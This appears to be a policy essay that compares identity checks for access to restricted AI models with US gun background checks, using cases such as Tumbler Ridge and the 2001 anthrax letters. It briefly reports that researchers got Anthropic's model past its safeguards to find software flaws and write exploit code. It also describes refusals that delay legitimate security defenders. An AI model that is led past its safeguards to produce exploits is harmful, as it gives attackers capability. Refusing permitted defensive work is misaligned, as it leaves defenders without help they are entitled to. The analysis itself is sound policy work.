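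Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organizations fill in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks." OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It does not say how it weighs these factors or what would disqualify an applicant.

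Applicants who fail OpenAI's checks may get another attempt, but the company says its support staff cannot override the decision or describe the checks behind it. OpenAI may fear that explaining the checks would help attackers pass them. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how often OpenAI refuses the wrong people. The FBI at least publishes how many gun denials it overturns on appeal.

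### What approval changes

OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for Red customers, completed 95.0 percent.

On these figures, Blue approval makes almost no difference to the most dangerous requests, so the important decision is whom to approve for Red. Blue approval is more useful for ordinary defensive work, because OpenAI removes the filters that would otherwise interrupt that work.

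The test measures only whether a model will answer, not how well. The cybersecurity model beat the general one at turning known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI says is because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Much of what a Red customer gains is therefore fewer refusals from a model that already had most of the skill.

OpenAI has since required Red customers to get separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cybersecurity model. By default, they can reach it through OpenAI's programming interface only from internet addresses registered in advance.

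Approved customers are still monitored and bound by legal terms. OpenAI's terms for organizations limit them to defensive, authorized work, forbid them to share access, and require them to report suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend them at its discretion. It says on the application form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

A customer may attack only systems that it owns or has permission to test. OpenAI does not say that it contacts the owners of targets, so enforcing this condition depends heavily on customers telling the truth. Monitoring may catch an obvious breach, such as a request that names a hospital the customer has no connection with, but a careful attacker would describe the target as a test system.

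AI companies can revoke access remotely, an advantage over gun control, where taking back a weapon can mean visiting the owner's home. According to its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks for individual Blue users, withdrew access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again.

### Biology customers must watch their own staff

OpenAI offers its biology scheme to organizations. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove who they are and where they work, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory would qualify more easily than a software company that wanted help with viruses.

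OpenAI also asks the organization to attest that it has controls against misuse by its own employees, including reviews of who has access, a named person responsible for insider threats, and "background checks where appropriate." The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. In its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions, OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls.

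This is sensible, because a university knows far more about its researchers than OpenAI could learn from a form. But OpenAI lets each customer decide which employees need a background check and which results disqualify them, so two laboratories could both truthfully attest to having such controls and still treat the same applicant differently.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other version, which is for cybersecurity and life sciences research and which only "vetted organizations" can use.

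When a classifier flags a Fable user's question, a weaker model often answers instead. For most Claude applications, Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Outside the restricted subjects, Fable and Mythos are nearly the same. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 percent.

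Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programs if its safeguards block their work. The Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, according to Anthropic. Companies that use Anthropic's API or Enterprise plan can apply for any level, and subscribers to several cheaper plans can apply for the Defense Access level. Nobody needs approval for everyday tasks such as fixing known flaws.

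Anthropic started with a few organizations that secure the world's most critical software. In April 2026 it gave them an earlier Mythos model through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to let them repair flaws before similar models became widely available. By August it was widening access. Choosing a few well-known organizations is easier than judging thousands of unknown applicants, but it leaves out small security teams, which may need the help most.

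Anthropic also asks some users for identification, whether or not they want Mythos. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company does this for "a few use cases" and as part of routine checks. The user shows Persona a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says it uses this information only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. A successful check confirms a person's name but reveals very little about what they plan to do.

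Anthropic also monitors Fable users after they get access. It keeps their data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It is building a system that will monitor use inside a customer's own storage, for businesses that do not want Anthropic to keep their data. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day retention, which leaves a gap in the monitoring of those customers.

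According to an earlier description of Anthropic's cyber program, approved security professionals had to accept data retention to join. That seems sensible, since these users face the fewest automatic blocks.

### Does anyone search a criminal record?

Neither company's published requirements for these schemes include a criminal-record search. OpenAI has not disclosed what its suitability and risk checks involve, so they could include one. The closest equivalents are the sanctions lists and the background checks that OpenAI expects biology customers to run on their own staff.

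NICS, the background check system for gun sales, is not open to private firms that want to vet software customers. An AI company could instead hire a commercial background-checking firm, as many employers do. But if its program accepted applicants from many countries, it would have to deal with records that are incomplete, sealed or held under different privacy laws.

Unlike courts, the companies have records of how customers have used their products. Anthropic says it may ban accounts that repeatedly break its rules. Neither company describes a shared list of refused or banned customers, so someone turned away by one may be able to apply to the other.

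### The order to exclude foreigners

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States. This required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which it could not do. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

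Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." Anthropic had no equivalent of the immigration databases that a gun background check can search, and checking IDs would not have solved the problem because most American driver's licenses do not show citizenship.

Nationality also had little to do with the weakness that prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a technique, which would work equally well for an American, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, they found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government lifted the order on June 30,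 after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that build a restricted model into their own tools might have to control access to those tools, including access by foreign employees and by automated programs that send requests on someone's behalf. For example, a company that runs a customer-service system on such a model could have to check its staff's nationality.

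### Checking who rents the computers

Governments can also require checks earlier, by the companies that rent out the computing power needed to train and run large models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that the US government set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Above it, providers would verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. Unlike the seller of a chip, a provider can cut off a customer at any time.

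In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. The identity requirement came from an order Trump had signed in 2021.

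Under a newer rule, advanced AI chips have required a license since November 19, 2026, if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Previously, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import.

To comply with the rule, somebody has to find out who the data center's large customers are and where they come from. That is much easier than checking millions of chatbot users, because few customers rent that much computing power. But the rule restricts companies by country and computing power, so it does nothing about one person in any country who wants help with an attack.

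### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Two were members of the attacker's family, and the other six died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had a warning about the attacker before the killings and did not pass it on.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its threshold for a report. It contacted the police only after the killings, and later found that the attacker had used a second account after the ban.

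A ban does little when a company does not know who its users are. After OpenAI banned the attacker's account, the attacker opened a second one. Checking identities and limiting each person to one account would have made that harder. It probably would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker used guns and not any skill that OpenAI restricts.

A report to the police might have done more, but this is uncertain too. The police had already been called to the home over the attacker's mental health. About two years earlier, they had taken guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. The police say the main gun used at the school was not one of those. As in Lewiston, a warning would have helped only if officers had acted on it.

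OpenAI told the Canadian government later in February that it had changed its rules. A user no longer had to name a target, a method and a time before the company would consider reporting the account, and it had brought in mental health and behavioral experts to help with difficult cases. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Under the new rules, it said, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

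The old threshold was too high for this case, but lowering it means reporting more people to the police. Many people who write about violence to a chatbot are working on a novel, venting anger or frightened by their own thoughts, and almost none will attack anybody. If they are reported, some may stop talking about their thoughts to anyone. Expert review should help, because reviewers can read whole conversations, which contain far more information than a gun buyer's form.

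British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered a public inquest into the deaths. The jury can recommend changes to prevent similar deaths, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible.

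## What does the firearm record imply for identity checks on AI?

A gun background check is most useful against people who have been in trouble before and least useful against someone whose first serious crime is a massacre. An AI company that screens users by identity and past conduct should likewise expect to turn away some of the many people who would misuse its models repeatedly, but to approve most of the few who are planning a first attack.

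A background check that misses mass shooters can still help prevent other gun deaths, and mass shootings cause well under one percent of the total. For the most dangerous AI skills, the rare attacker may be the larger problem. Most misuse is probably ordinary fraud and hacking, but companies restrict AI help with biology because they fear that one person could start an epidemic. An identity check that stopped nearly every fraudster would leave most of that risk in place.

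### A thousand fraudsters and ten mass attackers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use an AI model for petty fraud and an identity check blocks 90 percent of them. If each would have done about the same damage, the check prevents about 90 percent of the harm. The 90 percent figure is generous, since no study of gun checks has found an effect nearly that large.

Suppose ten other people want the model's help with a mass attack, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 65 percent. If the check blocks three of the ten, that chance falls only to 52 percent. Three in ten is close to the share of mass shooters in the Rockefeller data whose records barred them from having a gun.

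| Invented example with ten would-be mass attackers | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| No check, each has a 10% chance | 65% |
| The check blocks 3 | 52% |
| The check blocks 7 | 27% |
| The check blocks 9 | 10% |
| No check, but each has only a 2% chance | 18% |
| The check blocks 3, and the other 7 each have a 2% chance | 13% |

Blocking three attackers still cuts the expected number of successful attacks from 1 to 0.7, which would justify a great deal of paperwork if an attack could kill thousands of people. But while a country can tolerate the 100 fraudsters who get through, it may not be able to tolerate one successful attack with a contagious disease, so for that kind of harm the people the check misses matter more than those it stops.

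The example also assumes that the three blocked attackers are typical of the ten, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose instead that three are careless, with a 3 percent chance of success each, and seven are careful, with a 13 percent chance each, so the average is still 10 percent. If the check blocks only the careless ones, the chance of at least one success falls only from 66 to 62 percent.

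### What an AI company can do that a gun dealer cannot

People who propose identity checks for AI usually model them on banks rather than gun shops, as Egan and Heim did in their 2023 plan for companies that rent out computing power. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version, which covers AI tools for designing proteins and other biological material. Researchers would apply through a university, company or hospital that vouches for them. Software would compare the tool's output with known pathogens, and human reviewers would look for patterns over time that don't fit the research the person described.

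Comparing AI checks to bank checks makes them look better than they are in one respect. Someone laundering money usually has to move it many times, which gives the bank many chances to notice, whereas a mass shooter may need to visit a shop only once. A person who wants AI help with an attack probably falls somewhere in between. Developing a weapon would likely take many sessions, but a single answer might be enough for someone who already had most of the skill.

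The biggest advantage AI companies have over gun dealers is that they can see what customers do after approval. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a scientist developing a flu vaccine, whose designs will resemble parts of the virus. A reviewer would see the reason and let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate more closely if the same designs came from someone who claimed to be studying the genes of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A dealer who sold a rifle for deer hunting has no way to find out that the buyer is practicing for something else.

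A company can also cut off access immediately, whereas Illinois never collected the Aurora gunman's gun after revoking his card. But the user keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as working attack code, just as the gunman kept his gun. Cutting off access quickly therefore helps only if the company notices the problem early. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review each case before anyone loses access, which would avoid some mistakes but take some time.

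The third advantage is that a company can approve a small group for a stated purpose. The United States already does this through the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls laboratory access to the most dangerous germs and toxins. The program had 8,902 active security assessments of individuals in 2024. Spending ten hours on each would take about 45 people working full time for a year. Doing the same for the 22.4 million gun applications in 2021 would have taken more than 110,000 people.

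A small group also makes false alarms manageable. The imaginary test that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would produce about 89 false alarms among the laboratory workers, compared with 224,000 among the gun applicants. Investigators would have time to get to know 89 people fairly well, though they would still struggle to recognize an attacker who behaved normally.

The law also gives companies more freedom to refuse. Feldman and colleagues call access to biological AI tools "a privilege, not a right," so a company could refuse someone over a worry that would never stop a gun sale, such as a warning like the ones before Parkland or Lewiston. But it could also refuse an honest applicant because of a rumor, and might not have to explain why.

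### No agreed list, open models and resold access

NICS can search more than 100 million records because legislators spent decades deciding what disqualifies a gun buyer, and courts and police produced the files. Nobody has done this for AI. Feldman and colleagues suggest using existing US government lists, including the sanctions list, the list of foreign terrorist organizations and the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies and institutions. They would add anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes checking customers who want large amounts of computing power against global watchlists.

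These lists are worth checking because it costs little, but they would stop very few people. Hardly anyone has a conviction for a biological weapons offense, and a person planning a first attack would usually be on none of the lists. The gun list is much broader, and it still did not bar two-thirds of the attackers the Rockefeller team studied.

A better list might come from the AI companies' own records. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared registry of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that someone banned by one company could not just sign up with another. This would be the nearest equivalent to NICS, and better in one way, because it would record misuse of AI tools instead of unrelated crimes.

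It would also spread one company's mistake to all the others. Some people who challenge a gun denial win, partly because written rules define what counts as disqualifying. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever adopts their plan, which seems like a serious omission for a registry that could shut a scientist out of a whole field.

Even a perfect registry would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Feldman and colleagues accept that these models "bypass access control entirely." Publishing one resembles a private gun sale but is harder to control, because a sale transfers one gun, while any number of people can copy a published model and the developer can't recall the copies.

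Few mass shooters seem to have bought their guns privately, but most could pass a check at a shop and so had no reason to look elsewhere. Open models could still matter, because if AI companies' checks became strict enough to turn more attackers away, more of them would have a reason to download a model instead.

How much this weakens a check depends on how good the open models are. In the invented example, suppose the three blocked attackers all switch to an open model that gives each a 5 percent chance of success instead of 10. The chance of at least one successful attack is then 59 percent, compared with 52 percent if they give up and 65 percent with no check. If the open model is as good as the restricted one, the check does not reduce the risk from people willing to switch.

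Customers who pass the check can also give or sell their access to others, as straw buyers do with guns. A straw purchase usually arms one person, but a customer who resells access to a model could serve hundreds.

Attackers already use both open models and illegally resold access. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency mostly blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets other programs use a model, and the resellers sell access to it without permission. The hacking software was originally intended for authorized security tests.

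This is good evidence that identity checks at the leading companies don't cover a large share of AI-assisted hacking. It is weaker evidence that dangerous skills are leaking out of the restricted programs, because the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Some may have chosen open models because the checks kept them away from stronger ones, and others to save money. The agency's figures can't distinguish between these motives.

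Companies can make it harder for customers to resell access. OpenAI normally lets customers use its strongest cybersecurity model only from registered internet addresses, which probably helps because a customer cannot pass on an office's internet address as easily as a password. A company can also notice when a small dental software firm suddenly starts using a model the way a hacking group would. Neither measure would help if the approved customer did the attacker's work for them.

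### Does a name on file deter attackers?

Supporters of identity checks can reasonably argue that checks deter misuse even if they can't detect intentions. A person who has shown a passport knows that the company can connect their requests with their name, and may decide not to misuse the model. Feldman and colleagues say the main strength of their plan is deterring people who act alone and making misuse harder, not catching everyone at the start.

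Deterrence probably works on many fraudsters and ordinary hackers, who want to enjoy the money and stay out of prison. It works less well on people who don't expect to survive. Peterson and Densley found that more than half of mass public shooters died before anyone could arrest them, 35.5 percent by suicide during the attack and another 20 percent by provoking the police into killing them.

Gun buyers can already be traced, and this did not deter these attackers. Most of those whose gun source is known bought from a licensed dealer, so they had put their names and addresses on a federal form. Some may have wanted the public to know who they were. Peterson and Densley write that a small number of people in crisis come to believe mass violence will bring them recognition after death.

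Mass shooters may be the wrong comparison, though, for someone who plans to attack through a computer or with a disease. A gunman has to be at the scene, but a hacker can be in another country, and someone who releases a germ could leave before anybody fell ill. Attackers who can escape have more reason than mass shooters to fear a record of their requests. People working for a hostile government have less reason to fear one, because their own police will not arrest them. Feldman and colleagues also concede that such governments could set up fake institutions to pass the checks.

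Records can also help after an attack, because quickly finding an attacker who plans to strike again could save lives. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organizations and two US senators, in two batches three weeks apart. Identifying the sender after the first batch might have prevented some of the deaths.

Finding a suspect took years. The Justice Department announced in 2010 that investigators had interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents, carried out 80 searches and collected 5,730 environmental samples. The government publicly called Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attacks, a "person of interest," and in 2008 it paid him a settlement worth several million dollars.

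An AI company that had users' names and complete records could search them much faster than investigators could test thousands of samples. But investigators would first need a reason to suspect that the attacker had used that company's AI, because the germ wouldn't show which model had helped to make it. Without that suspicion, the records would help only if the company had noticed something itself.

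### The scientist who was already approved

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biological defense laboratory in Maryland, mailed the anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. Ivins had worked at the laboratory since 1980, and his job gave him legitimate access to anthrax. The Justice Department found that he had acted alone. He died in July 2008, apparently by suicide, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

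The scientific evidence was less certain than the FBI's conclusion suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's finding that the anthrax came originally from a flask at Ivins's laboratory. But the committee said the data did not rule out other sources, and the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately. The flask could not have been the immediate source, because someone must have grown more of the bacteria from it.

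The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also relied on nonscientific evidence, so doubts about the genetics do not clear him. The lesson about approved insiders depends on the FBI being right about him, which seems likely but not certain.

If it was right, a check on outsiders could not have stopped the attack, because the laboratory had trusted the attacker for more than twenty years, but a better check on its own staff might have. CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues In Anthrax Case* (2011), an Associated Press story, reported the conclusions of a court-authorized panel made up mostly of psychiatrists. The panel found that Ivins's long psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if the people vetting him had known about it.

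They could easily have known. Ivins left the history off his annual medical forms, but he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy, and he had named on disclosure forms a psychiatrist who treated him about a year before the Army laboratory hired him. Investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records. This looks a lot like the Charleston case, where the FBI examiner knew which police department to call but didn't.

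The panel already knew the outcome, which made the warning signs easier to recognize. Many people with a psychiatric history do excellent and harmless work in laboratories, and disqualifying all of them would remove at least hundreds of people for each dangerous one. It might also lead scientists to avoid treatment. His colleagues had more specific information. According to the panel, many saw his condition getting worse in his final months and did not report it.

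The Army also acted slowly once it had reason for concern. In November 2007, six years after the attacks and after the FBI had searched his home, it removed his access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters. He could still enter laboratories until March 2008, when the Army suspended that access because he had not immediately reported an accident.

Concern about insiders later led President Obama to order closer scrutiny of people who work with the riskiest microbes. The aim, according to the homeland security news site HSToday, was to prevent another attack like the anthrax letters. The resulting rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012), requires laboratories with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, to assess staff before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

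The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) describes a process that starts with a list of "restricted persons", which is nearly the same as the list of people barred from having guns. It also includes members of terrorist organizations and, unless they are permanent US residents, citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism.

The next stage goes much further than any American gun check. The laboratory can interview the applicant, check their qualifications and talk to former employers and other references. It can consider several arrests that never led to a conviction, which a gun check would generally ignore. Once workers are approved, the laboratory must give people a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. If a worker falls into one of the restricted categories, the laboratory must remove their access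 immediately.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people, or about one for every 500 active assessments. That is a much lower rate than for gun checks, probably because most of the people assessed already had jobs at a laboratory that had screened them. The low rate doesn't show whether the vetting catches dangerous people. Neither does the lack of another anthrax attack, since such attacks were extremely rare before the rules changed.

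The closer scrutiny would have had a fair chance of flagging Ivins, but the list of restricted persons alone probably would not have flagged him. He had seen psychiatrists, which does not restrict someone the way a court ruling or a commitment does. The system therefore depends heavily on employers asking questions and colleagues speaking up. OpenAI relies on the same things when it makes biology customers responsible for their own staff.

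Mass shooters are often insiders too. Peterson and Densley found that about half already had a connection to the place they attacked. So did every attacker at a factory or warehouse, and about 90 percent of those at schools and universities. Many knew the security procedures and could get around them. People who run an AI program that approves whole organizations should expect some of its worst cases to come from inside an approved one.

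### Identity, conduct or capability?

Few serious supporters of identity checks claim that the checks are enough. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, argues that controlling access makes misuse less likely and provides a foundation for overseeing how people use the tools. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert at NTI, calls such protections part of a "layered defense." Feldman and colleagues support checks on users partly because software can recognize a known pathogen but cannot reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so they would rather ask whether the user is trustworthy.

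The firearm record is a weak objection to any of them, but a strong one to a company that checks passports, approves people and then becomes less vigilant.

Jennifer Kerber makes a more ambitious case for checks in *AI Platforms Are Going to Need Receipts*. She points out that the major misuse cases of the past year ran on accounts that had already passed sign-up, and concludes that companies need to verify identity before giving access. Her employer, Socure, sells identity checks. Her evidence also has the same problem as the 77 percent figure for mass shooters, because an account that failed sign-up could not have produced a misuse case.

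The main alternative to checking identity is to concentrate on what people do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, separates identity checks from monitoring and from controls on what the model can do. American gun law relies heavily on identity checks and includes almost no monitoring. Peterson and Densley think this is a mistake for preventing mass shootings, because most potential attackers have no criminal record. They want schools and large employers to make it easy to report threats, and trained teams to respond before an attack.

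For AI, monitoring conduct has one clear advantage over checking records, because it can catch a first-time attacker. But it is hard to do without knowing who the users are. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who then opened another account. Feldman and colleagues note that a record of suspicious requests is much less useful if nobody can say who sent them. They also admit that a patient insider who misuses a tool slowly would be difficult to spot. Each side of the argument tends to understate how much monitoring and identity checks depend on each other.

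Limits on capability don't require a developer to identify dangerous users. In the invented example, cutting every attacker's chance of success from 10 to 2 percent did more than blocking seven of the ten attackers. A developer could refuse certain help even to approved customers, leave dangerous material out of a model's training, or keep a model's files private. Feldman and colleagues oppose openly releasing the most capable biological tools, and suggest that the US government could use export controls or conditions on research funding. They expect this to slow the tools' spread but not stop it.

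Restricting an AI capability for everyone burdens the people who need it for good reasons, just as a ban on large magazines applies to every sport shooter. Such a restriction is easier to justify when the capability has very few legitimate users. Designing a more contagious virus might qualify, although some vaccine researchers would disagree. Finding flaws in software clearly doesn't, because thousands of people do it to protect the systems that everyone else uses.

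Some limits can apply outside the model. A biological design is harmless until somebody makes it, and US guidance from 2024 asks companies that manufacture DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. Feldman and colleagues warn that an attacker could order from abroad, so they want controls on design tools as well. In cybersecurity, the equivalent is fixing weaknesses. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and repairing a flaw works whether the attacker uses a restricted model, an open one or a stolen account.

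### Who pays for the checks?

Identity checks burden people who would never misuse anything, most obviously by reducing their privacy. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that when companies collect driver's licenses, passports and selfies, they create a store of data that hackers will want to steal. He is writing about laws that make websites check users' ages, but identity checks for AI raise the same problem. He adds that even systems that show a website only a mathematical proof of someone's age require an earlier identity check, so the sensitive data still exists somewhere.

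SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, from July 2026, Anthropic's identity checks could also include a digital template of the person's face. The company said this would affect only a small number of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. That is better than banning them without an appeal, but users have criticized how long Persona keeps data, and a stolen face template is worse than a stolen password because people can't easily change their faces.

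This objection is strongest against checking everyone. Asking a billion people for a passport to find a handful of attackers would create an enormous target for thieves and still miss most of the attackers. It is much more reasonable to check a few thousand people who want help with dangerous work, many of whom already go through tougher checks for their jobs.

Unequal access is harder to fix. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense research institute, warns that decisions about who may use the strongest models are quietly moving from open politics into national security. The US order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 is the clearest example so far. It excluded British and Canadian security teams as well as hostile ones, and voters in Britain and Canada had no say in it.

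Feldman and colleagues would also favor people at established institutions. They argue that someone without a laboratory has little reason to use a tool that could design a dangerous virus, and they would let universities sponsor independent researchers. This is reasonable in biology, where a design is of little use without a laboratory to test it. The argument doesn't apply to cybersecurity, where a talented person with a laptop can find an important flaw and may have no employer to vouch for them.

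Checks can also slow down the defenders they are supposed to help. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes running into refusals from Anthropic's Claude, registering for the company's verification program and getting approval a few days later. That delay is a minor nuisance for someone planning a security test next month, but it is far too long for a hospital whose systems are under attack. An attacker using a downloaded model doesn't need approval at all.
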